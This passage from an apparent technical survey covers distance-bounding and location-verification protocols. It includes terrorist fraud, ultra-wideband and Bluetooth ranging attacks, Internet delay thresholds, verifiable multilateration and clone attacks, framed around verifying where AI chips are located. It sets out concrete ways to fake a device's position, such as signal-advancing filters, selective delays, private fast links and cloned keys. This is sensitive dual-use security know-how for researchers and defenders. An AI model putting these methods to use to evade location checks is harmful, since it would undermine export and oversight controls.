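Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay designed SKI, which builds on the three-challenge protocol. The verifier chooses the registers at random and sends them to the prover in masked form, so a dishonest prover can't influence their contents. In each session the verifier also picks a random selection of key bits, and both sides compute whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. They use this single result in place of the key bit in every round, so a dishonest prover can no longer keep it from an accomplice by withholding information about some rounds. An accomplice who gets help in enough sessions can reconstruct the key.

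According to Boureanu and colleagues, the best attacks on SKI succeed in each round with probability 3/4 for distance fraud, 2/3 for an outsider and 5/6 for an accomplice. The last figure comes from a prover that supplies two correct replies per round and a random third. The verifier asks for the random one a third of the time, and half of those replies are wrong. The verifier must therefore require more than 5/6 of the replies to be correct, which limits the noise that SKI can tolerate to less than 1/6. (Avoine and colleagues give 2/3 for the accomplice, because they assume that the prover hands over only one of the three replies.)

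Boureanu and colleagues proved that no attack does substantially better, provided the pseudorandom function's output also stays safe to reveal when mixed with the key. Earlier authors had argued that any pseudorandom function would make their protocols secure. Boureanu and colleagues refuted this by constructing pseudorandom functions that break six published protocols, including Hancke and Kuhn's. Some help a dishonest prover, like the functions with a special nonce mentioned earlier. Others let an outsider use the prover's earlier replies to assemble a nonce that makes the prover reveal its key. These functions are artificial, and Boureanu and Vaudenay accept that the attacks may be impractical with ordinary ones, but the original arguments did not rule out such attacks.

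Fischlin and Onete based their protocol on the older Swiss-Knife protocol and used separate keys for the slow and timed phases. Their test for terrorist fraud gives everything the accomplice saw to a second attacker, who then attempts mafia fraud. If the second attacker does better with this information than without it, the prover's help was transferable and the attack does not count. They also suggested a deliberate backdoor that lets an accomplice pass again later, an idea that SPADE adopted.

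Protection against accomplices takes many more rounds. In *Optimal Proximity Proofs*, Boureanu and Vaudenay compared the two protocols with their design, DB1, assuming that noise spoils 5% of rounds. They required the verifier to reject fewer than 1% of honest provers and accept fewer than 0.1% of cheaters.

| Protocol | Rounds against distance fraud | Rounds against mafia fraud | Rounds against terrorist fraud |
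|---|---|---|---|
| SKI | 84 | 48 | 181 |
| Fischlin and Onete | 84 | 84 | Not comparable |
| DB1 | 14 | 14 | 54 |

DB1 needs fewer rounds partly because its challenges and replies have three possible values, so a guess is right only a third of the time. DB2, by the same authors, is for hardware that can send only single bits. It resists all three frauds but needs more rounds against distance fraud than the theoretical minimum. DB3 reaches the minimum for distance and mafia fraud but doesn't protect against terrorist fraud.

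Researchers disagree about whether that protection is worth having. Hermans and colleagues argue that designing a protocol to leak its key in certain situations weakens it. Boureanu and Vaudenay reply that one can prove that honest provers are safe, and they favour the protection if the trade-offs are reasonable. They still regard mafia fraud as the most credible threat.

The survey by Avoine and colleagues found few protocols that protect against every fraud. Terrorist fraud always succeeds against nine of the eleven protocols in its table of success probabilities. The other two, Swiss-Knife and SKI, have no attack that is certain to succeed, but Swiss-Knife is vulnerable to Hancke's attack when it tolerates noise. The survey found that protocols generally resist mafia fraud better than distance fraud, probably because relays were the original concern. Some designs let the prover know some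 challenges in advance so that it can detect an outsider, but a dishonest prover can use the same knowledge to reply early.

The survey counts one protocol as clearly better than another only if it is better on every criterion, including memory use and the need for a final slow phase, and it does not name a single best protocol. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) similarly finds that SKI does not outperform older designs but has the advantage of security proofs. The proofs are hard to compare because researchers disagree on how to define terrorist fraud. Some require that the accomplice gain an advantage in later attempts, while others require that someone could reconstruct the key from what the nearby parties saw. One early definition was so strict that it arguably ruled out every protocol.

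### Checking protocols by computer

Software can search for attacks that people overlook. In *Automatic analysis of distance bounding protocols*, Malladi, Bruhadeshwar and Kothapalli (2010) adapted a tool for analysing ordinary security protocols and used it to test a simplified version of Brands and Chaum's protocol. This version had one exchange of nonces instead of the bit-by-bit rounds, and encryption instead of XOR. The tool found a mafia fraud when the prover's committed value could be read in advance, but not when the value was secret. It also found an attack in which a more distant device passes off a nearby prover's replies as its own, which is the pattern of distance hijacking.

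In 2026, Jangid and colleagues used the proof tool Tamarin to model how paired Bluetooth devices and Wi-Fi Direct groups reconnect, with any number of users, devices and sessions. They found that an attacker can relay or replay messages to learn whether two devices belong together, and so track their owner. Their redesign adds fresh session keys, replies that look the same whether or not the devices belong together, and a distance-bounding check. They used Tamarin to confirm that the redesign has the intended privacy and distance-bounding properties.

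Following earlier work by Mauw and colleagues, the model checks the order of events and contains no distances or clock readings. It requires that the honest prover issued the accepted reply after the verifier sent the challenge and before the verifier received the answer, and that no attacker could have constructed that reply earlier. Jangid and colleagues assume that nobody compromises a device or leaks a key, so their result covers attacks by outsiders but not fraud by a dishonest prover.

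### A prover that gives its key away

A distant prover can give a copy of its key to an accomplice near the verifier. The accomplice can then compute everything the prover could, just as quickly, so the verifier receives the same messages at the same times as it would if the prover were there. If it accepts the prover at that place, it must also accept the accomplice. Researchers exclude this attack from the definition of terrorist fraud because no protocol based only on messages and timing can prevent it.

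Malladi and colleagues derive the same conclusion in their formal model. If the prover shares all its secrets, the accomplice can produce every message without further help. They add that the prover can often share only what the accomplice needs for the timed replies and relay the rest, as in the attacks on Brands and Chaum's protocol and on Hancke and Kuhn's.

Boureanu and Vaudenay call the strongest guarantee in this literature soundness. If the verifier accepts, the parties near it must have enough information, collected over several sessions if necessary, to pass as the prover again. Vaudenay's *Sound Proof of Proximity of Knowledge* achieves soundness for provers with public keys, in a protocol called ProProx. Soundness establishes that the information in the key is nearby, but not which device holds it. If the owner of an AI chip can copy its key, copies at several sites can therefore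 deceive several verifiers at once.

Malladi and colleagues suggest that the verifier can rule out partial sharing by timing a step that requires the private key itself, such as decrypting a message. A distant prover would then have to give an accomplice the key for the accomplice to answer in time. But decryption is slow, and each millisecond allowed for it could let a cheater with much faster hardware be almost 150 km farther away.

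## Processing time, signal tricks and network delay

In every system, each nanosecond of timing slack lets a cheater whose signals travel at the speed of light be 15 cm farther away, and each millisecond adds 150 km. In short-range radio systems, the slack comes mostly from the prover's electronics and the shape of the signal. On the Internet, it comes from indirect routes and congestion.

### Replying within a nanosecond

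According to Rasmussen and Čapkun, radios of the time typically needed at least 50 nanoseconds to decode a challenge bit, so even with a very fast XOR, a protocol left room for a cheater to appear at least 7.5 m closer than it was.

Their own prover sends the challenge back without decoding it first. The verifier transmits its challenge bits on one radio channel. Using only analogue components, the prover shifts the incoming signal to one of two other channels, chosen by its next committed bit, and retransmits it, so each reply contains both bits. An ordinary radio in the prover decodes the challenges more slowly, and the prover signs both bit sequences at the end. The prototype replied in less than 1 nanosecond, so a cheating prover could appear at most 15 cm closer than it is.

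Commercial equipment can be far slower. The ultra-wideband radio used in *UWB-based Secure Ranging and Localization* (Tippenhauer and Capkun, 2012) took about 75 microseconds to process each request. The table shows what a cheater with instant hardware could gain if the verifier subtracted the normal processing time.

| Prover's hardware | Processing time | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue reflection | Under 1 nanosecond | 15 cm |
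| Fast decoding of each bit | 50 nanoseconds | 7.5 m |
| Full digital conversion, decoding and reply | 170 nanoseconds | 25 m |
| Commercial ultra-wideband radio | 75 microseconds | 11 km |

The commercial radio could not include a challenge in its ranging messages either, so Tippenhauer and Capkun used the device's address as the challenge. The prover changes its address every round, following a secret list it shares with the verifier. The verifier calls the right address in half the rounds and a random one in the other half, which an honest prover ignores. A cheater that answers early has to guess whether to answer. The verifier takes the longest valid distance as its bound, because a cheater can shorten any single one with a lucky guess. Tippenhauer and Capkun implemented the protocol only for provers that the verifier trusts, since 11 km of slack would make it useless against a dishonest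 one.

### Deciding early and committing late

A receiver normally waits for part of a radio bit before deciding whether it is a 0 or a 1. In an example from Avoine and colleagues, the honest receiver decides halfway through each bit, while an attacker with a better receiver decides after a tenth. The attacker can then spend up to four-tenths of a bit relaying the value and still deliver it in time for the honest receiver's decision. If a bit lasts 1 microsecond, doing this to both the challenge and the reply hides 0.8 microseconds of round-trip travel, which corresponds to a distance of 120 m.

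A sender can also begin transmitting before it knows which value to send. It starts with a signal that could become either value, then commits to the right one late in the bit, strongly enough for the receiver to decide correctly. The receiver times the bit's arrival from the start of the signal, so its estimate is too early, even though no signal has travelled faster than light.

Clulow and colleagues recommended making each bit as short as possible, or having the receiver decide its value as early as possible. Both measures make reception less reliable, which is one reason protocols have to tolerate wrong bits. Avoine and colleagues report a growing view that designers cannot fully follow these recommendations in practice.

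### Ultra-wideband ranging

Ultra-wideband radios in phones and cars use pulses of about 2 nanoseconds. In *Ghost Peak*, Leu, Camurati and colleagues (2021) calculate that an attacker could gain less than 60 cm by sending such pulses early. They still made devices 12 m apart appear to be touching, by attacking how the receiver measures arrival time.

Because of legal limits on transmission power, the ranging mode used in iPhones sends many pulses that are usually too weak for the receiver to read individually. Both devices derive the pulse pattern from a shared secret key. The receiver compares the incoming signal with this pattern at each possible arrival time. The strongest match may come from a reflection off a wall, so the receiver also looks for a weaker, earlier match that might be the direct signal. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern can create a false early match by transmitting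 pulses at carefully chosen power levels.

Leu and colleagues did this with a $65 device, against pairs of Apple chips and against Apple chips communicating with NXP and Qorvo chips. Up to 4% of attempts succeeded, whereas they give about one in a million as a typical limit on false acceptances for a gate and a far lower one for mobile payments. The IEEE 802.15.4z standard defines the messages but does not specify how a receiver should find the earliest arrival. Manufacturers keep their methods secret, so Leu and colleagues could not tell whether other settings would have stopped the attack.

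A receiver can ignore weak early matches, but it may then overestimate the distance when something blocks the direct path. In *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions*, Anliker, Coppola and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to make the match occur earlier in such a receiver, and they credit a 2024 paper by Luo and colleagues with showing how to secure such systems. The standard also has a second mode with fewer, stronger pulses that the receiver can read individually, which makes the security much easier to establish.

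The next version of the standard, 802.15.4ab, is nearly finished. Its planned improvements include better accuracy and reliability for "high-integrity ranging", according to IEEE 802.15's *Task Group 4ab (TG4ab)*. IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the standard, expected to submit the new version for final approval in December 2026. The FiRa Consortium (2025), an industry group, has started adding the new features to its 802.15.4z-based specifications for ultra-wideband products.

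These standards mainly protect two honest devices from an outsider, such as a thief relaying a car key's signal. In the simplest form of ultra-wideband ranging, one device subtracts the other's processing time, as in authenticated ranging. Both devices also have the secret pulse pattern in advance, so a dishonest prover could send its part early. Guarding against a dishonest owner requires a protocol in which the reply depends on a fresh challenge.

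### Bluetooth and Wi-Fi

Earlier Bluetooth devices estimated distance from signal strength, with errors of about 3 to 5 m. Bluetooth 6.0 introduced Channel Sounding, which measures round-trip times and compares the phase of radio waves at several frequencies. *Interference-Aware Tone Selection for Bluetooth Channel Sounding* (2026) puts its accuracy at around 1 m. *Bluetooth® Channel Sounding*, from the industry body Bluetooth SIG, advertises centimetre-level accuracy and built-in protection against ranging attacks.

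Bluetooth Channel Sounding uses signals only 1 or 2 MHz wide, compared with about 500 MHz for ultra-wideband. A narrow signal cannot change quickly, so each bit lasts longer and its shape is easier to predict. Bluetooth therefore relies on the receiver to detect signs of tampering. In November 2025, the Bluetooth SIG disclosed an attack that periodically amplifies the signal to bias the measured arrival time, and added a test that detects it.

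Anliker and colleagues found a different attack that the existing tests cannot reliably detect. A smooth signal's value a short time ahead is roughly its present value plus its rate of change multiplied by that time:

x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt × x′(t).

An electronic filter can calculate the right-hand side from the incoming signal without identifying any bits. Its output looks like the same signal shifted earlier in time. The approximation works because narrowband signals change slowly, and it fails for abrupt changes, which no filter can predict.

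In simulations, the filter advanced the signal by about 60 nanoseconds, which shortens the measured distance by 18 m if the attacker applies it in both directions. A physical circuit shortened it by about 20 m on 1 MHz signals, but lacked a noise filter that would have reduced the gain slightly. None of the three detection tests suggested in version 6.2 of the specification could reliably distinguish the attack from ordinary noise. Anliker and colleagues sent the signals through cables to a software receiver and did not attack commercial Bluetooth devices over the air. They also did not build equipment to follow Bluetooth's rapid channel changes, but they regard those changes as an engineering problem rather than a lasting defence. They consider phase measurements vulnerable too, so combining phase and timing measurements does not reliably solve the problem.

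Secure ranging under the IEEE 802.11az standard keeps Wi-Fi's long symbols but makes their contents harder to predict. *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) warns that known keys or reused counters can make the signal predictable again, allowing an attacker to transmit a copy early. Such an attack should leave traces of interference, but few practical methods can detect them reliably.

### Choosing a threshold on the Internet

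An error of 18 m could let an attacker unlock a car, but it is negligible for a country-level check, which allows milliseconds of slack. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. Congestion can matter even more. IAPS reports an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a 356-millisecond round trip gives a distance bound of more than 53,000 km, which excludes no place on Earth.

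In proposals for locating AI chips, the verifier is a server at a known place, called a landmark. Suppose a landmark is 1,000 km from the border of a restricted country. A signal travelling at the speed of light in vacuum takes 6.7 milliseconds to reach the border and return. If the landmark accepts only replies faster than that, no chip beyond the border can pass, however good its connection. But an honest chip 700 km from the landmark also fails, even with a perfectly straight fibre, because its round trip takes 7 milliseconds. Based on a moderate amount of experimentation with real network timings, IAPS thinks a time limit set by the vacuum speed of light could reject honest chips in more than half of cases.

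A threshold based on fibre speed is 10 milliseconds, which gives the honest chip at 700 km a margin of 3 milliseconds for detours and delays. But a device on a link that carries signals at nearly the speed of light in vacuum can pass from 1,500 km away, 500 km beyond the border.

A landmark might instead base its threshold on typical Internet routes. The table gives the greatest distance from which each kind of connection would then pass, assuming that an honest chip's route is 1.47 times the straight-line distance, as in the Moscow example, and ignoring delays in network equipment.

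| Threshold based on | Round-trip limit | Honest chip, ordinary route | Cheater, straight fibre | Cheater, near-vacuum link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum speed | 6.7 ms | 450 km | 670 km | 1,000 km |
| Fibre speed | 10 ms | 680 km | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| Ordinary Internet route | 14.7 ms | 1,000 km | 1,470 km | 2,200 km |

Two measures make the vacuum-speed threshold more practical. A landmark can repeat the measurement and keep the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time. This is safe if each challenge is a long random number that a cheater cannot guess, so every valid reply gives a sound bound on its own. (With the ultra-wideband attack, by contrast, unlimited retries would help the attacker.)

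The operator can also place landmarks near the chips and far from the border. If an honest chip is 50 km from the landmark, straight fibre uses only 0.5 of the 6.7 milliseconds. The remaining 6.2 milliseconds allow for detours and delays without letting in a device from beyond the border.

### Private fast links

IAPS quotes Gondree and Peterson's 2013 work on locating data in the cloud, which assumes that remote sites have no private network "of significantly better quality than the Internet" between them. They acknowledged that providers who rent dark fibre might undermine this assumption. According to IAPS, other authors often make the same assumption without stating it, and nobody has calculated how much time an adversary could save.

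Dark fibre is installed but unused optical cable that a customer can lease as a private line. It avoids much of the congestion and routing delay of the public Internet, but light travels no faster in it than in other conventional fibre. In the table, a cheater with dark fibre can therefore defeat the threshold based on ordinary routes, but not the one based on fibre speed. Defeating the fibre-speed threshold requires a faster medium, such as a chain of radio links.

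A satellite link helps less than its signal speed suggests, because the signal has to travel up and down as well as across. Through a satellite 550 km above the ground, a device can meet the 10-millisecond threshold from at most about 1,000 km away, hardly farther than through straight fibre.

The cost of dark fibre would not deter a well-funded smuggler. IAPS estimates it at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk. It adds that many likely adversaries probably have such lines already and could send the extra traffic over them at negligible cost. A cheater may also add delay on purpose, which helps them when a verifier estimates a position from several measurements.

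### Signing inside the timed exchange

Distance bounding would be much simpler if the verifier could send a random number and time how long the prover took to sign it and send the signature back. Rasmussen and Čapkun attribute this idea to Beth and Desmedt but reject it for short-range radio because even the fastest signature hardware is far too slow.

If a door reader allowed 0.1 milliseconds for signing, a cheater with much faster hardware could be almost 15 km away.

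A landmark with a 6.7-millisecond threshold can count the signing time as travel time. On straight fibre, 0.1 milliseconds of signing reduces the honest chip's range by 10 km, but a cheater who signs instantly gains nothing, because the threshold includes no allowance for processing. Sending a 1,500-byte packet over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes only 12 microseconds, which reduces the honest chip's range by another 1.2 km.

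The signing hardware still has to be reasonably fast. A security token that takes 100 milliseconds, like the one in Avoine and colleagues' example, would miss the threshold even right next to the landmark. Any hardware fingerprint the chip computes during the exchange is subject to the same limit.

A signature inside the timed exchange also replaces the dozens of single-bit rounds. It blocks terrorist fraud too, because the timed step then requires the private key, as Malladi and colleagues suggested.

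## Combining distance bounds into a position check

A timed reply to one verifier places a device inside a disc. To locate it within the disc, positioning systems use multilateration, which combines the device's distances from several known points. On a flat map, one distance puts the device on a circle. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third shows which is right. Measured circles rarely meet at exactly one point, so the system finds the best-fitting point.

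This works if the device cooperates. A dishonest device can delay its replies by a different amount for each station. This lets it choose how much each circle grows and so move the best-fitting point.

### Moving the estimate with selective delays

In *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010), Gill, Ganjali and colleagues tested this kind of cheating against constraint-based geolocation, a method for locating computers on the Internet. Each landmark first exchanges timed messages with the others to learn how delay grows with distance on its own connections. It then times the target's replies and converts the delay into the radius of a circle. The method reports the centre of the region where the circles overlap. With honest targets, its designers had found mean errors of 78 km in Europe and 182 km in the United States.

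Gill and colleagues simulated the method using delays they had measured between 50 machines on PlanetLab, a research network. Each machine took a turn as the target, with the other 49 as landmarks. Each target tried to appear at 50 false places, 40 of them at American universities and 10 outside North America, for 2,500 attempts in all. The target knew where the landmarks were and delayed its replies to those that were farther from the false place than from the true one. It could not speed up its replies to landmarks that were closer to the false place.

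The table shows how well this worked for false locations within North America. The cheater either estimated the delays it needed from the speed of light in fibre or knew exactly how each landmark converted delay into distance.

| | Cheater uses fibre speed | Cheater knows the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the intended false place | 1,143 km | 671 km |
| Canadian machines' attempts to appear in the US that succeeded | 65% | 89% |
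| Moves within 45 degrees of the intended direction | 74% | 91% |
| Attempts undetected by a limit on the region's size | 36% | 17% |

The cheater could usually choose the direction of the move but not the exact destination, and longer moves were less accurate. Outside North America, the cheater missed the intended place by at least 4,947 km.

The defence in the last row of the table discards any result whose region is larger than a million square kilometres, because added delay enlarges the circles and therefore the region where they overlap. This caught most attempts, but a cheater using fibre speed still went undetected 74% of the time when it moved less than 1,000 km.

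Enlarging a circle never removes a point from it, so if the region contained the cheater's true position before the attack, it still did afterwards. The mistake was to report the centre of the region as the cheater's location.

More elaborate methods also locate the routers along the path. They are more accurate for honest targets, but Gill and colleagues found them worse against a cheater who controls a large network and can invent routers inside it. Half of the attempts by North American targets ended within 680 km of the false location, or within 50 km if the cheater also gave the routers misleading names. Every European machine that tried to appear in the United States succeeded. The regions generally became smaller, so a limit on their size would not have exposed the attack.

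Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot later showed in *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (2017) that cheaters can forge their location far more accurately than this, often well enough to choose which country they appear to be in.

### Verifiable multilateration

Čapkun and Hubaux had already proposed a defence for wireless networks, called verifiable multilateration, in *Secure positioning of wireless devices with application to sensor networks* (2005). It uses distance bounds from at least three verifiers, which report to a central authority.

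1. Every verifier in range runs a distance-bounding protocol with the device and reports its bound. Let bᵢ be the bound from verifier i, which stands at (xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. The authority looks for the position (x, y) that fits the bounds best. The distance from this position to verifier i is dᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)²), and the authority chooses x and y to make the sum of all the (bᵢ − dᵢ)² as small as possible.
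3. The authority checks that every dᵢ differs from bᵢ by no more than δ, a tolerance for measurement error.
4. The authority checks that (x, y) lies inside at least one triangle with verifiers at its corners.

The authority accepts the position if it passes both checks. The verifiers don't need closely synchronised clocks, because each one times its own exchange.

For the triangle check, the authority takes each side in turn, going round the triangle in one direction. For the side from verifier i to verifier j, it calculates

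f = (y − yᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢ) − (x − xᵢ)(yⱼ − yᵢ).

The sign of f shows which side of the line the point is on. If all three values have the same sign, the point is inside the triangle.

The scheme works because a device could appear at another point inside the triangle only by seeming closer to at least one verifier than it is, which distance bounding prevents.

To prove this, suppose the device is at P but reports its position as Q, a different point inside the triangle. Draw the perpendicular bisector of PQ. The points closer to Q than to P are exactly those on Q's side of this line. If no corner of the triangle were closer to Q than to P, all three corners would lie on P's side or on the line itself, and so would the whole triangle, since a triangle cannot extend past a line that has all its corners on one side. But Q is inside the triangle and on the other side of the line, so at least one corner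 must be closer to Q than to P.

The proof doesn't require P to be inside the triangle, so a device outside cannot claim a position inside either. (Čapkun and Hubaux use a different argument, with circles around the three corners that all pass through P and together cover the triangle.)

### A worked example

Suppose three verifiers are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with 10 km sides, at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 8.66). A device at the centre, (5, 2.89), is 5.77 km from each of them. The table shows the distances the verifiers would have to measure for the device to appear at two other points.

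| Position | Distance from (0, 0) | Distance from (10, 0) | Distance from (5, 8.66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position, (5, 2.89) | 5.77 km | 5.77 km | 5.77 km |
| False claim inside, (5, 5) | 7.07 km | 7.07 km | 3.66 km |
| False claim outside, (5, −5) | 7.07 km | 7.07 km | 13.66 km |

To appear at (5, 5), the device can delay its replies to the two bottom verifiers by about 8.7 microseconds each. But its reply to the top verifier would have to arrive 14 microseconds earlier than light allows. If the device delays the first two replies anyway, the bounds are 7.07, 7.07 and 5.77 km. The best-fitting position is near (5, 3.83) and misses each bound by 0.8 to 0.9 km. With a tolerance of, say, 100 m, the authority rejects that position.

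All three distances to (5, −5) are longer than the true ones, so the device can produce them by adding delay. The resulting bounds agree exactly, and the tolerance check alone would accept the false position. The triangle check rejects it, but would also reject an honest device at (5, −5). Verifiable multilateration can therefore confirm that a device is at a point inside the triangle, but a device inside can always appear to be outside.

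The scheme gives the same protection against an outsider who delays an honest device's signals. If it uses authenticated ranging instead of distance bounding, it protects only against outsiders.

Three verifiers are enough to detect that somebody has enlarged a distance, but not always to tell which distance. With more verifiers, the authority can calculate the position separately in each triangle of verifiers. It trusts the bounds from triangles that give a consistent position and treats the others as suspicious.

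Three verifiers are too few where height matters, because a device on the ground could delay all three replies and appear to be in the air above the triangle. In this case, Čapkun and Hubaux use at least four verifiers, at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and accept only positions inside it. The same proof works with a plane halfway between P and Q instead of a line.

### Tolerance and coverage

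A larger δ rejects fewer honest devices but gives a cheater more room to falsify its position. Čapkun and Hubaux set it to three times the standard deviation of the calculated position. Using published measurements from an ultra-wideband system over distances of up to 50 m, they found a standard deviation of less than 0.5 m in the middle of the triangle and up to 1 m near the verifiers. The authority has to fix δ in advance for the worst case, here 3 m, because if δ depended on the calculated position, a cheater could shift that position to where δ was largest.

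Near the sides of the triangle, a cheater can gain much more than δ. In the 10 km triangle, a device at (5, 1) is 5.10 km from each of the bottom verifiers, while the point (5, 0), on the bottom side, is 5.00 km from them. If δ is 100 m, the device can answer these two verifiers immediately, delay its reply to the top one, and appear to be almost on the side, 1 km, or ten times δ, from its true position. The tolerance is much less useful to a device outside the triangle that is trying to appear inside. A device at (5, −1), just outside, would have to appear 1 km closer to the top verifier than it is to pass as being at (5, 0).

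The triangles also have to cover the whole area of interest. Čapkun and Hubaux simulated verifiers with a radio range of 250 m in squares from 500 m to 2 km across, and found that random placement needed many more verifiers than a regular pattern of triangles. Some verifiers need to be on or beyond the area's boundary, or devices near the edge will not be inside any triangle.

To reduce the number of fixed verifiers, Čapkun and Hubaux also designed SPINE, in which wireless sensors measure distances to their neighbours and check them with triangles formed by other sensors. They simulated it in a 100 m by 100 m square, using sensors with a range of 25 m. With 80 sensors, each had an average of ten neighbours whose distances it could use for ordinary positioning. Giving each sensor ten verified distances took at least 110 sensors. SPINE is also weaker than a system with trusted verifiers. If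 only one triangle checks a distance, an outsider can enlarge that distance and one other so that all the measurements still agree.

### One reply for all the verifiers

In verifiable multilateration, the device answers each verifier separately and can choose a different delay for each one. Shmatikov and Wang remove that choice in *Secure Verification of Location Claims with Simultaneous Distance Modification* (2007). In one of their protocols, a single verifier sends an unpredictable challenge, the device broadcasts one reply, and every verifier records when it arrives. If the device delays the reply, its apparent distance from every verifier grows by the same amount.

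The device at the centre of the 10 km triangle can then no longer appear at (5, −5). It would need to add 1.3 km to its distance from each bottom verifier and 7.9 km to its distance from the top one.

A device at P can appear at Q only if the distance from Q to a verifier exceeds the distance from P to that verifier by the same amount k for every verifier. The verifier positions that meet this condition form one branch of a hyperbola with P and Q as its focal points, or a straight line if k is zero. A false claim can succeed only if all the verifiers lie on that curve or line.

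Four verifiers at the corners of a rectangle can never all lie on one branch of a hyperbola. Opposite sides of a rectangle are parallel and equally long, but when two parallel lines each cross the same branch twice, the segments between the crossings always differ in length. Four verifiers in this arrangement can therefore check a position anywhere on the map, including outside the rectangle. Shmatikov and Wang consider this important because a device could otherwise claim to be far from a wireless network while eavesdropping in the middle of it. With randomly placed verifiers, the authority may need seven if it must choose them in advance, but three or four are enough if it can choose after seeing the measurements.

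Another version uses only the differences between arrival times, so the verifiers don't need to know when the device sent its signal. They then need synchronised clocks, which must be extremely precise if the signal is radio.

Shmatikov and Wang also have the verifiers vote on the device's location, to allow for dishonest verifiers that help the device. In their simulations, only a few honest verifiers' measurements agreed on any one wrong location, so the version based on arrival times needs only slightly more honest verifiers than dishonest ones.

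These results depend on all the verifiers receiving the same signal. A device with directional antennas could send each verifier a separate signal with its own delay, if it knew where the verifiers were. On the Internet this takes no special equipment, because a computer already sends a separate packet to each landmark.

### A triangle check over the Internet

Verifiable multilateration also assumes that an honest device's distance bounds are close to its real distances. Detours and congestion make this unrealistic on the Internet. In *CPV*, Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot describe Client Presence Verification, which compares delays with one another instead of converting each one into a reliable distance. It checks whether a client, such as a web browser, is inside a triangle of three verifiers, without calculating its exact position.

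The check compares the area of a triangle with the total area of the three triangles that a point forms with each pair of its corners. The two are equal if the point is inside the triangle, and the total is larger if the point is outside. In the 10 km triangle, which has an area of 43.3 km², the total is 43.3 km² for the centre and 93.3 km² for (5, −5). The verifiers can calculate all these areas from the lengths of the sides, without coordinates.

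Client Presence Verification uses delays as the lengths, treating a millisecond as a kilometre since only the proportions matter. It estimates the delay in the faster direction of each connection, because Internet delays often differ between the two directions. For 13% of 80 pairs of verifiers, the faster direction took less than half as long as the slower one.

The verifiers cannot trust the client to report these delays, so each verifier sends the client a signed timestamp, which the client forwards to all three. Each measurement covers the trip from one verifier to the client and on to another. For each pair of verifiers, the method keeps the shorter of the trips in the two directions. This leaves three sums of two delays each. If the sums are 7, 8 and 9 milliseconds, the delays between the client and the three verifiers must be 3, 4 and 5 milliseconds.

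A dishonest client can delay the timestamps. If it raises the last sum from 9 to 13, the calculated delays become 1, 6 and 7 milliseconds, so the added delay makes one verifier seem closer. However, Abdou and colleagues prove that this cannot make a client outside the triangle appear to be inside it. That would require reducing at least one of the three sums, and the client cannot speed up its messages.

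The proof assumes that delays measure distance exactly, which is not true on the Internet. A client outside the triangle with unusually fast private links could have smaller sums than its distance suggests. Measured error rates are therefore a better guide to how the method performs with ordinary connections.

Abdou and colleagues tested it in April 2013 with 80 PlanetLab machines in the United States and Canada. They used 34 triangles, ranging from roughly the size of Maryland to that of Spain. Across all the triangles, 146 clients were inside and 2,301 were outside but claimed to be at the centre. The verifiers measured the delays 600 times for each client and accepted the client if a large enough share of the rounds passed the area check and two related checks.

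| Honest clients counted | Honest clients rejected | Outside clients accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All those inside the triangle | 12–13% | 7–9% |
| Only those well away from the sides | 2% | 1% |

The second row leaves out honest clients whose distance from the nearest side was less than a tenth of that side's length. Clients near the sides are hard to classify, as in verifiable multilateration, and a tolerance that accommodates them also lets in more outsiders. An earlier paper, *Location Verification on the Internet* (2014) by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, gives only the lower error rates in its abstract, and its conclusion swaps the two.

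Even the higher error rates are probably too low for new clients, because Abdou and colleagues chose the best tolerance and acceptance threshold for each triangle using the same clients on which they then counted the errors. The method did better when clients were farther away, rejecting 97% of the 1,803 false claims from clients more than 200 km from the place they claimed. It also needs far fewer than 600 rounds, since the error rates for clients well away from the triangle's sides levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds, which took one to two minutes.

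*Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) summarises this work together with Server Location Verification, a counterpart for checking where a server is.

### One clone near each verifier

Čapkun and Hubaux point out that verifiable multilateration fails if several devices can pass as one. Suppose a cheater copies a device's key to three clones and puts each 1 km from a different corner of the 10 km triangle. To make the device appear at (5, 5), the two bottom clones delay their replies by about 40 microseconds and the top one by about 18. The verifiers then measure 7.07, 7.07 and 3.66 km, which match the distances to (5, 5), so the position passes both checks although no device is there.

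A single device failed at this because it was too far from the top verifier. Each clone is close to its own verifier, so it only has to add delay. The clones do not need to communicate during the check, as long as they have agreed on the false position beforehand. Adding a fourth verifier to form a pyramid just means the cheater needs a fourth clone.

Clones also defeat Shmatikov and Wang's protocols, because each clone can send its own signal to the verifiers near it. An attacker can defeat Client Presence Verification without copying a key. The client forwards timestamps that the verifiers have signed, but doesn't sign them itself, so any accomplice inside the triangle can forward them in its place. To deter this, Abdou and colleagues suggest requiring a proof of work, a deliberately demanding computation.

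Čapkun and Hubaux suggest tamper-proof devices that nobody can clone, or verifiers that recognise each device by small peculiarities of its radio signal. Either would give the device something that is hard to copy, which is the exception the 2009 theorem allows.

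## Why cooperating devices can fake a position

Verifiable multilateration fails against clones because each verifier times a separate exchange and cannot detect that a different clone answered each one. A stricter protocol could time the verifiers' challenges to reach the claimed point at the same moment and require an immediate reply that depends on all the challenges. If a single device were anywhere else, its reply would then reach at least one verifier late, but the protocol would not necessarily expose cooperating clones.

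In 2009, Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that cooperating devices can defeat any positioning protocol if the honest device differs from them only in its location.

### The model and the theorem

Chandran and colleagues start from cases where someone's location is a reason to trust them. A customer trusts a bank teller because she is behind the bank's window, not because she showed credentials. The Pentagon might want to send a message that people can read only inside its base in South Korea, so that an enemy who had stolen the base's secret key still could not read it. They therefore ask whether a device's position can serve as its only credential.

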